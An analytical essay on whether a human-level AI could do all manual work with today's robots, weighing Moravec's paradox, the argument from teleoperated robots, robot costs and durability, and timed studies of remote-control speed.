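# Whether human-level AI could do all manual work with the robots that exist today

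## Moravec's paradox and what "solving robot control" would mean

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find intellectually hard are often easier for machines than perception and movement. It is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. The AI pioneers Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made much the same point in the 1980s.

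The paradox bears on whether human-level AI could do the world's manual work with the robot arms, hands and humanoids that exist now, or whether the work would have to wait for better machines. Human-level AI here means an AI that matches a capable person at thinking tasks. People can already do chores by remotely controlling these robots that the robots cannot reliably do alone, and some observers conclude that only intelligence is missing. Others reply that robot hands lack the touch, strength and durability that much manual work needs, and that engineers will take years to supply them.

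Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. By his estimate, natural selection has been refining sight, balance and grasping for about a billion years. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so there is little reason to think human brains do it efficiently. The difficulty of copying a human skill should therefore be roughly proportional to the skill's age. Old skills, such as picking up a cup, also seem easy because people don't notice the work involved. This misled many early AI researchers, who had written programs for logic and algebra and expected vision and common sense to follow shortly. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do.

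The argument is about how hard human skills are to reverse-engineer, but an engineer may reach the same result by a route that evolution never took. Software now routinely recognises faces and voices, for example, though both are ancient skills. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further and argues that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers have found worth working on, and doesn't predict what will be hard for machines. That seems about right as a warning. The paradox is a pattern in the history of AI with a plausible explanation, and it can't settle what a future AI will be able to do with robot hands.

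### Two readings of the paradox

Moravec located the ancient skill in the brain's sensory and motor regions. On that reading, movement is hard because it takes a great deal of computation and learning. If so, a robot fumbles because its program is inadequate, and a good enough program would fix the problem without new motors.

But natural selection shaped the hand as well as the brain. Human skin is full of nerve endings that respond to pressure and vibration. Soft fingertips deform around an object, so a slightly wrong grip can still work. Muscles in the forearm pull the fingers by tendons, which keeps the fingers light, and all of these parts heal when they wear. Some of the skill of starting a nut on a bolt may lie in the hand itself. On this second reading, the robot falls short because of its body, and no program can make up for that.

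When a robot crushes a tomato, the failure looks the same from the outside whether the software or the hardware caused it. If the robot's camera images and motor currents held enough information to show that the grip was too tight, a better program could have used it. If no sensor picked up the pressure, or the motors could not make so small an adjustment, the hardware was at fault.

They also overlap, because a clever program can infer a missing measurement from the ones it has, or pick a strategy that doesn't need it. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) write that software progress has frequently compensated for hardware limits in robotics. Their example is the company Physical Intelligence, which has done high-precision tasks with only simple grippers. But they mention this only in passing, in a report about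 manufacturing, and success on some precise tasks doesn't show how many others could be done the same way. Face and voice recognition are also weaker precedents than they seem, because cameras and microphones were already good enough and only the software had to improve. The dispute is over whether robot hands are already good enough too.

### What a robot consists of

A robot for manual work has sensors, a computer, actuators, and a gripper or hand at the end of its arm. The sensors usually include cameras and encoders, which measure the angle of each joint, and sometimes torque sensors, which measure the twisting force at the joints. The computer runs a policy, which is a program, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. After the robot moves, the sensors register the result and the cycle repeats. The control rate is the number of new commands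 the robot gets per second, measured in hertz. At 50 hertz, it gets one every 20 milliseconds. A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs robot movements.

An actuator is the part that produces motion, in most robots an electric motor with gears. Denain and Rivière explain that motors spin fast but produce little torque, so a reducer, the gearbox between motor and joint, trades speed for torque. This lets a small motor lift a heavy limb. The gear ratio is the number of times the motor turns for each turn of the joint. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the joint moves at a hundredth of the motor's speed with up to 100 times its torque, depending on how much is lost to friction. A typical humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers.

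Degrees of freedom are the independent ways in which a mechanism can move. A door hinge has one. A loose object in space has six, since it can shift along three directions and turn about three axes, so an arm needs at least six joints to bring a tool to any position and angle within its reach. The common gripper, which has two jaws that open and close, adds one more. Suction cups, also widely used in factories and warehouses, have no fingers. Robot hands with several fingers add the most. Some of these use a few motors to curl many joints together, while others have a motor for nearly every joint. A human hand has more than twenty degrees of freedom by the usual counts.

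Tactile sensing means measuring pressure, slip, vibration or shape at the robot's skin. Many grippers have no tactile sensors, so the policies controlling them must rely on cameras and motor current. This matters most for dexterous manipulation, which means grasping, turning, fitting and using objects in ways that require fine control of contact and force.

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely, seeing through its cameras and moving its limbs. Some set-ups add force feedback, which lets the person feel the forces on the robot, for instance through a motorised handle. Teleoperation replaces the robot's policy with a human brain and leaves the rest of the robot unchanged, which is why the argument from remote control is so influential in this debate.

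### The robots that exist

Most robots that can handle objects are factory arms. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, reports that 5 million were in operation in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new ones in 2025, 59% of them in China, and the forecast for 2026 is 655,000. The federation uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an industrial robot, which requires only, roughly, a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of motion. Such an arm typically stands in one place and repeats a programmed movement with a tool chosen for one job, so even a perfect control policy would not enable a welding arm to make hotel beds.

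Other kinds of robot are far more numerous, though mostly of no use here. Denain and Rivière estimate 2025 production at 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, 16 million drones and 81,000 four-legged robots. They put robotic arms at 570,000 and humanoids at about 16,000.

Estimates of the number of humanoid robots for 2025 vary widely. The federation counted about 7,000, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Its count excludes consumer and military robots. The robots it includes don't need legs, but they must look human-like and operate autonomously in places designed for people. Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's figure of more than 13,000 for the same year, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* agrees with the Epoch AI estimate.

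Counts for 2026 are higher and vary at least as much. Counterpoint Research (2026) counts more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) cites a figure of nearly 25,000 for the same period from the market researcher IDC. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports a Chinese industry body's claim of over 40,000 from China alone. Different definitions of a humanoid probably explain much of the spread. The newest figure is Counterpoint's count of more than 38,000 in the first nine months, reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

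Few of these machines do work that someone would otherwise be paid for. According to Counterpoint Research, over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were still only testing humanoids, some with fewer than ten and others with fewer than a hundred. The federation's press release, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), adds that most current applications are specialised and often require human teleoperation. This seems inconsistent with a definition that requires autonomy.

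The low rate of useful work is not evidence about the hardware. A humanoid with either poor hands or a poor policy would end up in a research laboratory or on a stage, even if the other were excellent.

### Three claims

People on both sides of the argument switch between several meanings of "solving robot control." Three claims, each stronger than the last, need to be distinguished.

1. **The parity claim:** AI reaches control parity, the condition in which it steers a given robot as well as a practised person steers the same robot.
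2. **The most-work claim:** existing robots, steered that well, could do most of the manual work that people now get paid for.
3. **The all-work claim:** existing robots, steered that well, could do all of it.

The parity claim is about AI, and the other two are about hardware. Parity compares how well an AI and a person control the same robot, so it can hold even if the robot is nearly useless. If a practised person needs ten minutes to button a shirt through a robot's grippers, an AI that also needs ten minutes has reached parity. The most-work claim could be true today even if every suitable robot sat idle because no operator was cheap enough to run it. Human-level AI doesn't guarantee parity, because its definition covers only thinking tasks. Moravec's paradox is a reason to expect that AI could reach human level on those tasks without reaching parity in robot control.

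An AI might eventually control a robot better than any person can, because it can read every joint sensor directly and doesn't have to use a headset and a pair of handles. A human pilot's success at a task proves that the hardware is good enough for it, but the hardware may still be good enough if the pilot fails.

In these claims, "existing robots" means designs that a customer could buy or an engineer could build today without a new invention, rather than the units already in service. Billions of people do physical work, and a few million factory arms could not replace them however well an AI controlled them, so manufacturers would have to build many more robots.

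Full automation means that no human physical labour is needed anywhere in a production chain, so robots would have to do all of the manual work rather than most of it. Robots that did 95% of the work would transform the economy, but nearly every chain would still need people somewhere.

### Why the answer matters

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how fast the number of robots could grow if robots built factories that built more robots. It reports that the latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. With today's physical technology and cheap, abundant AI to run it, it tentatively estimates that a doubling would take on the order of a year. Going from 5 million robots to a billion takes a little under eight doublings, or about eight years at the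 faster pace and 46 at the slower one.

They reach the estimate in two ways. One asks how fast physical capital can make more of itself:

doubling time ≈ value of the capital ÷ value it adds in a year

For US manufacturing in 2022, this gives a doubling time of $5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion, or about two years. (The note prints billions, evidently a slip, and its summary table inverts the fraction, but the worked examples use it correctly.) Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the time. But automated plants can run day and night, and the authors think AI management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Overall, they estimate roughly a year or less.

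The other method, to which they give less weight, asks how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of labour a year, so if it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. The authors acknowledge that this is too simple, because a robot population doubling that quickly would need new factories within weeks. Allowing for this lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, though AI that replaced the human planning and engineering included in a robot's price might halve it. The appendix ends with a vaguer estimate, "on the order of a few years", so the one-year figure is best treated as rough.

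Both methods explicitly assume that AI can manipulate robots as well as people manipulate their own bodies. This is a much stronger condition than control parity, which only requires an AI to control a robot as well as a person at its controls. The payback calculation imagines humanoids that do every physical task as well as a human and cost the same as today's robots. In effect, the estimate assumes that the all-work claim is true and that the robots work at human speed.

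If the condition fails, the effect depends on how it fails. If robots can do every task, but only slowly, the loop still runs and takes longer. With *s* as the robot's pace relative to an average worker's, the simple payback time is 100,000 ÷ (40,000 × 3 × *s*) years, or 10/*s* months. The paper uses *s* = 2, which gives its figure of five months. A robot at a quarter of human pace would need 40 months.

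Suppose instead that robots can do most tasks but never the rest. People would have to do the remaining work, and the number of people available would limit how many robots could be built. Say, for illustration, that each new robot, together with its share of new mines and factories, requires 100 hours of work that only people can do. Ten million people working 2,000 hours a year could then support at most 200 million new robots a year, and growth would stop compounding at that point. If each robot required 1,000 hours, the limit would be 20 million. The first limit is about 4,000 times the 50,000 or so humanoids that Counterpoint Research expects for 2026, and the second is about 400 times that number. The less work that only people can do, the later it would slow the explosion. How much of this work would remain is disputed.

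In the remaining case, AI cannot steer robots well enough to replace people at all, but it can still direct human workers, which is the stage Forethought places first. Cameras and microphones would follow each worker's actions, and the AI would give advice in real time and reorganise whole factories. Forethought guesses at a factor of 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run firms and 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs, which it rounds to a tenfold rise in physical output. That rise would be enormous, but it would happen only once because the number of people to direct is limited.

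Hardware also affects how fast a build-up could begin. Denain and Rivière, who assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion, calculate that current world output of reducers would limit production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030. Their baseline robot has fairly simple hands. If the industry switched to hands with many more actuators, each robot could need three times as many reducers or more, and finger reducers are so much smaller that existing suppliers may lack the capacity to make them.

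## The argument from remote-controlled robots

The main argument that today's robots lack only intelligence starts from teleoperation. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. After hours of practice, people can steer existing robots through a wide range of manual work.
2. A human-level AI could steer the same robots at least as well.
3. The robots are cheap enough to build in large numbers, and the AI would be cheap enough to run them.
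4. Existing hardware is therefore enough.

The clearest short version of the argument is an answer in the online discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*. It describes a hypothetical cheap program that operates a robot exactly as well as an ordinary person with the same sensors and hours of practice. According to the answer, making such robots would immediately become "wildly profitable", and there would be billions of them within a few years. The answer is almost certainly by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist. He takes the same view under his own name in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, where his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) includes "using arbitrary teleoperated robots after very little practice".

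A comment under Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, probably also by Byrnes, applies the argument to AI far beyond human level. According to the article, robots have no training data comparable to the enormous stock of text that language models learn from, and even superintelligent researchers would need slow, expensive trials on real machines to find better control algorithms. The commenter replies that the AI could skip this research and pilot the robots directly. People learn to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, and an AI would hardly count as superintelligent if it couldn't do much better.

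That is a good reply to the data problem. But the article also argues that today's robots could not do every human task even with the best possible software, because their hands are weak and have little sense of touch. In response, the commenter, who admits to not being a hardware expert, offers only an impression that remote-controlled robots are more capable and affordable than people think.

### How strong the premises are

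People learn to operate unfamiliar machines quickly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimates that it takes them tens of hours, helped by skills they already have. *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, apparently by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, puts it at a few hours to become passable and months to become proficient. Someone with a few hours of practice is therefore still a beginner, and a fair test of a robot's body needs a more practised operator. Only trials can settle the separate question of how wide a range of work the robots can do.

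Some roboticists think robot bodies are already good enough. In 2024 Eric Jang, who was leading AI work at the humanoid maker 1X, wrote that the hardware was ready. In *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021), written when he was a Google researcher, he had said that four-legged robots and five-fingered hands lasted only a few hundred trials before they started to wear down or break. Hardware may have improved between 2021 and 2024, and manufacturers can avoid delicate hands by fitting simple grippers. But by 2024 Jang worked for a company that sold humanoids, and the customers he mentioned used them for guarding, which involves little handling of objects.

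The premise about AI pilots follows from Byrnes's definition of AGI, but it needs a separate argument if the AI matches people only at thinking tasks. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do all remote jobs, including mechanical engineering and animation, would have to master real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, the skills needed to operate a machine. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because an animator can spend an hour on one second of movement, whereas a robot's pilot has to react immediately when a cup starts to slip.

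Self-driving cars suggest that AI may not learn physical skills as fast as people do. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, points out that they are taking much longer to learn to drive than teenagers. The example is weaker now that Waymo's driverless taxis operate in more than ten American cities. In the longer essay, Binder attributes Waymo's slow expansion to the maps and custom software it prepares for each new city, and expects that a human-level AI would not need them.

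General AI models might also be able to control existing robots remotely. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, describes a language model in a data centre controlling any robot with an internet connection. The robot would need no new sensors, motors or on-board computer, only software that lets the model read its sensors and send it commands. Isola acknowledges that the model's slow thinking and limited internet speeds still cause long delays between commands, but expects engineers to overcome these problems.

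Binder's longer essay lists Unitree's G1 humanoid at $13,500 and 1X's NEO at $20,000. The G1 is the size of a child, so its price is a poor guide to the cost of a machine that can lift heavy boxes. Forethought cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs recently dropped by 40% a year, compared with an earlier forecast of 15–20%. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, an earlier post by Byrnes, describes the general pattern of experience curves, in which greater demand may briefly raise a product's price, but manufacturers learn over time to make it more cheaply. The cost of an hour's work also depends on how long the robots last, which their purchase prices don't show.

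Byrnes concludes that the robots would be hugely profitable, which requires only that they do a large amount of paid work. If all three premises hold, they support that conclusion, and perhaps also the claim that the robots could do most manual work. The premises can't establish that the robots could do all manual work, because robots that can do a wide range of tasks may still be unable to do some.

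On the other hand, no single robot has to do everything. Another participant in the hardware-or-software discussion gives the example of a janitor, whose job is extremely hard for one machine but might suit a fleet of robotic mops, drones and chair-stackers if it were split into a hundred simple tasks. In that case, a pilot's failure with one humanoid would be weak evidence of what existing hardware as a whole can do.

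### Why so few people steer robots for a living

One objection is that if robots can do so much under human control, companies should already be hiring people to control them. It comes from an online discussion of a forecast by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), who gave a less than 1% chance that by 2043 AI could do almost all valuable work as cheaply as people. Christiano commented that how good the robots need to be depends on how good the AI is. In his view, powerful AI could use existing robots, weak AI would need wildly superhuman ones, and for AI in between, humanoids would be good enough even if they cost millions of dollars each.

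The respondent, almost certainly Sanders, argued that existing robot bodies could not do most human jobs even with a human-level AI in control. Human bodies repair themselves, last for decades and have rich senses built in. As evidence, the respondent noted that remote-controlled robots are rare. Plenty of people around the world would be happy to steer robots for $1 an hour, but employers are not hiring them.

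Christiano answered that this was a misunderstanding. He had used "powerful AI" to mean AI above human level, and he too assumed that a merely human-level AI would need cheap, human-like bodies. He then called the matter a digression. The exchange therefore contains no defence of the claim being challenged.

The usual defence is that a remote-controlled robot doesn't save a wage. The employer has to pay the operator and also buy the machine, so it is cheaper to have the same person do the job by hand. Binder makes this point, writing that remote control has been worthwhile only where a person could not be present. A participant in the hardware-or-software discussion similarly blames return on investment rather than hardware or software, since people remain far cheaper than robots for many jobs.

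### What an hour of robot work costs

A rough sum shows how far this defence goes. The cost of getting as much done as a worker on the spot does in an hour is:

cost = (price ÷ lifetime + upkeep + control) ÷ pace

Price is what the robot costs, and lifetime is the number of hours it works before replacement. Upkeep is the hourly cost of repairs and electricity, control is the hourly cost of the pilot or the computing, and pace is the robot's speed relative to the worker's.

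Suppose the robot costs $20,000, like the NEO, and lasts 10,000 hours, which is five years of ordinary working weeks or about fourteen months without a break. With upkeep of $1 an hour, the machine costs $3 an hour before paying for a pilot or an AI to control it. An American pilot earns $20 an hour, equivalent to the $40,000 a year that Forethought uses for manual workers. A pilot in Manila earns $2 an hour, and the AI uses $1 of computing an hour. The lifetime, upkeep and computing cost are guesses for illustration.

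| Who steers | Cost per hour of running | Cost at full pace | Cost at half pace | Cost at quarter pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American pilot | $23 | $23 | $46 | $92 |
| Pilot in Manila | $5 | $5 | $10 | $20 |
| AI | $4 | $4 | $8 | $16 |

An American worker on site costs $20, so the American pilot is more expensive in every column. Even with a free robot that never broke, the pilot would be no cheaper, because the pilot's wage alone equals the worker's, and working more slowly through the robot would raise the cost of the job. So when pilots and workers earn the same, the rarity of remote-controlled robots is not evidence against the hardware.

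But the defence fails for people who would work for $1 an hour, and the objection was about them. The pilot in Manila costs only a dollar more than the AI, and a pilot on $1 an hour would cost the same as the AI. If robots could do American warehouse work at half the usual pace, a company could already get $20 worth of labour for $10 by hiring pilots abroad. Something other than wages must explain why this is rare.

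The result also depends on guesses about computing costs and the robot's durability. Working at half pace, the AI is cheaper than the American worker as long as its computing costs less than $7 an hour. An early human-level AI might cost far more, although Binder expects its price to fall to a fraction of a human wage within about a year. Durability matters at least as much. If the robot lasted only 1,000 hours, the hardware alone would cost $21 an hour, and the AI would be more expensive than the worker even if computing were free.

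Binder's own payback calculation also depends on durability. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. This assumes that it works at full human pace for 1,000 hours and that nothing is spent on computing or repairs. A robot that wore out by then would make no profit. In an interview with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has ground down (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). Better AI would not make that motor last longer, though Cotra thinks poor "brains" are a bigger limit than poor bodies.

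### Where the objection survives

One company already uses pilots in a country where wages are much lower. The Tokyo firm Telexistence has put shelf-stocking robots in the back rooms of more than 300 convenience stores, according to Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the philippines*. Staff at another company, Astro Robotics, monitor the robots from Manila. When a robot drops a can, one of them may put on a headset and use joysticks to pick it up. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) presented the arrangement as a way for Filipinos to work in Japan without moving there.

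The robots do most of the work on their own. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, a summary of reporting by Rest of World, says that about 60 workers monitor the machines and intervene about 4% of the time, for $250 to $315 a month. A job advertisement on Indeed offers fresh graduates 18,500 to 19,000 pesos a month, or roughly the top of that range. Aruco, a French website, reports that one pilot can supervise up to about fifty robots. At $2 an hour, that comes to four cents per robot. (If the 4% referred to working time, fifty robots would keep two pilots busy, so it may refer to the share of movements that go wrong.)

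Telexistence doesn't pay for full-time steering and have its robots do the rest of the shop's chores, but the reason may be the cost of steering rather than the limits of the robots. Tokyo's minimum wage in late 2025 was 1,226 yen an hour, about $8, or some $1,300 for a month of 160 hours. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* puts Japan's minimum wage at nearly $2,400 a month, eight times the pay in Manila, but that figure looks much too high. At the Tokyo wage, a robot steered from Manila at $5 an hour would need more than 60% of a shop worker's pace to break even. Existing robots could be slower than that and still be useful under a cheaper controller.

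The American case is harder to explain away, because a robot steered from Manila breaks even there at 25% of a worker's pace. Some possible reasons have nothing to do with the robot's body. Signals take time to cross an ocean, humanoids at $20,000 are new on the market, and employers may not want strangers looking through a camera in their buildings. In the longer essay, Binder adds that manufacturers have had little reason to build general-purpose bodies without software able to use them. This is a fair reply to the objection, but it weakens the claim that *existing* hardware is enough, since some of the necessary machines would still have to be designed.

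The remaining explanations are that the robots are too slow, break too often or can do too few tasks. An AI would remove the delay and the need to recruit pilots, but it would not stop the breakdowns. The rarity of cheap remote labour is therefore some evidence that the hardware is inadequate, though not very strong while the robots are so new. The evidence will become stronger if low-priced humanoids stay on sale for years and hardly anyone steers them from low-wage countries.

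Dangerous sites are a different test, because the pilot's wage is small compared with the cost or risk of sending someone in. Binder notes that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s and have built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles. These successes support the claim that machines under human control can do skilled work. But most of the machines were built for one setting, and in subsea construction engineers also design the fittings so that machines can connect them. Saving a pilot's wage would not justify sending a diver or a worker in a protective suit, so if a company still sends one, the available robots presumably could not do the job well enough.

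Binder also lists surgery, which fits his rule badly. The surgeon usually sits in the same room as the patient and uses the robot for its steadiness and small instruments. Remote control can evidently be worthwhile even when there is no danger or wage gap, if the robot's body is better than a hand for the task.

### What success and failure prove

If a person folds a shirt by remotely controlling a robot, the robot's motors must be strong enough, its joints must move far enough and its cameras must show enough to fold that shirt. In the longer essay, Binder accepts even demonstrations with a hidden operator as evidence of what a robot's body can do, and reasons that a body able to fold some shirts can presumably fold others. But a ten-minute demonstration doesn't show whether the robot would survive 10,000 hours of folding, or whether an AI would choose the right movements.

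A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the robot's body may not be the cause. The pilot may see the scene late or from a bad angle, have trouble matching human arm movements to the robot's joints, lack a sense of touch, or need more practice. *Embodied Robot Teleoperation Based on High-Fidelity Visual-Haptic Simulator* tested a system that used a physics simulation to give pilots a sense of weight, texture, inertia and impact. People using it did substantially better at remote pipe-fitting. The gain came from giving pilots more information, so a failure without the system would have made the robot's body seem less capable than it was.

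A little notation makes the asymmetry exact. Let *P* be the set of tasks that practised pilots can do through a given robot, and *B* the set that its body would allow under the best possible control. Then:

*P* ⊆ *B*

Trials with human pilots show which tasks people can do by controlling a robot remotely, but the robot's hardware may allow more. An AI that controlled the robot as well as the pilots could do the same tasks, and a better one could do some of any others the hardware allows. No AI, however intelligent, could use that robot to do a task its hardware doesn't allow. Trials could therefore prove that existing robots can do most manual work, by showing that pilots can already do most of it with them. They can't refute the claim by themselves, because a task that no pilot can do may still be possible with better control.

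An AI connected directly to the robot would not need the pilot's headset and handles. It would avoid the delay of a long-distance connection only if it ran on the robot or nearby, so Isola's puppeteer in a distant data centre would still have that delay.

The AI would have only the sensors that the robot has. Suppose a pilot drops a glass without feeling it slip. If the robot's fingertips measured the slip but the pilot's handles didn't pass it on, the AI would have the signal that the pilot lacked. If the fingertips measured nothing, the cameras and motor currents might show the slip too late or not at all. Experimenters can distinguish the two cases by giving the pilot every signal the robot records. If well-practised pilots with all these signals and no noticeable delay still drop the glass, the hardware becomes the more likely cause.

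## What robots can do with a person at the controls

The first premise of the argument from remote control is that people can steer existing robots through a wide range of work. Videos made this look plausible long before anyone measured it. In the late 2000s, researchers at Stanford University filmed PR1, a wheeled robot with two arms, tidying a living room under a person's control. In 2024, another Stanford group released Mobile ALOHA, a student-built robot with two arms and simple grippers on a wheeled base. Its pilots used it to vacuum, make coffee, empty a dishwasher, wash and hang laundry, make a bed and cook a meal. The parts cost about $30,000, or about $20,000 without the equipment that only a human pilot needs.

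Judging by films of Mobile ALOHA, a robot can do a lot of housework with grippers that have no sense of touch. But films usually show only the attempts that worked. Robots look less capable in timed trials against people using their bare hands.

### How a pilot's movements reach the robot

Each kind of control loses something different.

A leader arm is a copy of the robot's arm. The pilot moves the copy by hand, sensors read the angle of each joint, and the robot's joints turn to the same angles. This is fast and precise, and the pilot can hardly command a position that the robot can't reach. However, each model of robot needs its own matching leader arm. *Open-TeleVision*, by Cheng, Li and colleagues, also reports that leader arms could not yet operate hands with several fingers. Unless the leader arm has motors that push back, the pilot feels nothing when the robot's arm hits the table.

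A headset needs no matching arm. In the system that Cheng and colleagues built, it tracks the pilot's head, wrists and fingers and updates the robot 60 times a second. The robot's camera turns with the pilot's head. A program works out which joint angles would put the robot's wrists where the pilot's wrists are, relative to the head. Fingers are harder because the two hands have different shapes, so the program looks for the joint angles *q* that minimise

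Σ ‖α*v*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ(*q*)‖² + β‖*q* − *q*′‖²

Each *v*ᵢ is an arrow between two points on the pilot's hand, such as the wrist and a fingertip, and *f*ᵢ(*q*) is the same arrow on the robot's hand. The factor α corrects for hand size. The last term penalises sudden jumps from the previous angles, *q*′. The program matches seven arrows as closely as it can with a hand that has only six independent movements, so the finer motions of the pilot's fingers are lost. With a two-jaw gripper, it uses only the arrow from thumb to index finger, and the pilot closes the jaws by pinching. The system gives the pilot no sense of touch, so the pilot works by sight.

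Gloves measure the pilot's fingers directly, which avoids the errors cameras make when one finger hides another. Some also press on the pilot's fingertips. *Tactile Telerobot brings human-like dexterity to robots* (Mitchell, 2020) describes such gloves linked to a robot hand with touch sensors, which people used to type on a keyboard 5,000 miles away. But a program still has to convert the pilot's finger movements into movements for a different hand, and a glove can't stop the pilot's arm when the robot's arm hits an obstacle.

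Changing only the controls can halve the time a job takes. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), people took 48 seconds to move each rock with a joystick and 18 with a system that followed their gaze and gave software more of the work. Twenty operators in *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) had a median time of 5.4 minutes with a joystick and 2.5 with a touchscreen. The 30 participants in *PUPPET* (2026) took 95 seconds with a flat screen and 69 with a headset.

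Robots are also harder to control from a distance. In tasks that included unzipping a bag by a tab 16 millimetres across, *SPARK-Remote* (2025) found that leader arms clearly beat headset controllers and a three-dimensional mouse when the pilot was beside the robot. Moving the pilot away made the work slower and less predictable, but a force-feedback glove and a force controller recovered some of the lost time and greatly reduced emergency stops.

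### How much slower pilots are than bare hands

The most useful comparison comes from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*. They set ten household tasks: folding a towel, uncapping a pen, pouring water, opening a box and measuring it, passing a cup from one arm to the other, taking lids off bowls, picking up a spoon, and scooping salt, rice and soybeans. The robot had two ordinary factory-style arms that could each lift 3.5 kg, with a two-jaw gripper for four of the tasks and a five-fingered hand for the other six. The people who did the tasks by hand and by headset had more than three months' experience of remote control and an hour's training on the tasks. Each task had 40 trials under each method. Adding up the published results gives:

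| Control | Successful trials | Time for one round of all ten tasks | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 397 of 400 | 137 s | – |
| Headset | 309 of 400 | 1,465 s | 10.7 times |
| Leader arms | 328 of 400 | 1,090 s | 8.0 times |
| Leader arms with force feedback | 360 of 400 | 990 s | 7.2 times |
| Leader arms with force feedback and software guidance | 394 of 400 | 844 s | 6.2 times |

The times count only successful trials, so they leave out the time lost to failures. The ratios are also rough. Picking up a spoon took 19 seconds on average by hand and almost five and a half minutes with the headset. People using their hands took longer to pick up the spoon than to scoop salt with it, which suggests that they were not hurrying or that the timing included more than the described task.

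In the last row, a program trained on earlier successes and failures made the leader arms harder to push in directions that tended to go wrong. Failures dropped from 40 to 6 with the same robot arms and hands, so most of the earlier failures must have come from poor control. Even with this guidance, the work took six times as long as it did by hand.

*TeleDex* (Rayyan, Gilles and Cui, 2026) found a smaller gap with less experienced people. Seven newcomers each strapped a phone to one arm, practised for two minutes and controlled a robot with a multi-fingered hand. All seven completed all three tasks. Moving three objects across a surface and back took 74 seconds with the robot and 23 seconds by hand. Pressing marked piano keys took 76 seconds against 21, and taking an object out of an egg carton took 19 against 7. The robot took about three times as long, but the person working by hand was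 moving at the pace of someone giving a demonstration, and the gap would have been larger at a normal working pace.

Cheng and colleagues had four graduate students control the Unitree H1 humanoid after about five minutes of practice. The students succeeded every time at four tasks. Sorting ten drink cans took 66 seconds on average, fitting six cans into slots two centimetres wider than the cans took 58, and folding a towel took 34. When the headset showed the view from one camera instead of two, success at fitting the cans fell to 71%. The researchers also filmed the robot, under a pilot's control, drilling through a wooden board with a one-kilogram power drill and using a pipette to fill a tube 1.5 centimetres wide. They consider both tasks nearly or completely impossible with a two-jaw gripper. The H1's motors have some play in their gears and are not very accurate, but a person watching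 the result can correct for that.

Practice quickly reduces failures. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), newcomers aligning a laboratory robot succeeded less than half the time in their first two attempts and every time by the sixth. In *TRIP-Bag* (2026), ten people used leader arms after watching only a three-minute video, and all of them eventually completed the first of two tasks. Novices in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) put a mug in a box in 53% to 74% of trials, depending on how the display showed the robot's hand, while experts managed 90%. Practice also makes operators faster, but not enough to match working by hand. With the best camera view in *SPOT* (2026), newcomers steering a humanoid took 14% to 53% longer than experienced operators. Zhou and colleagues' headset pilots had months of experience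 and were still ten times slower with the robot than by hand.

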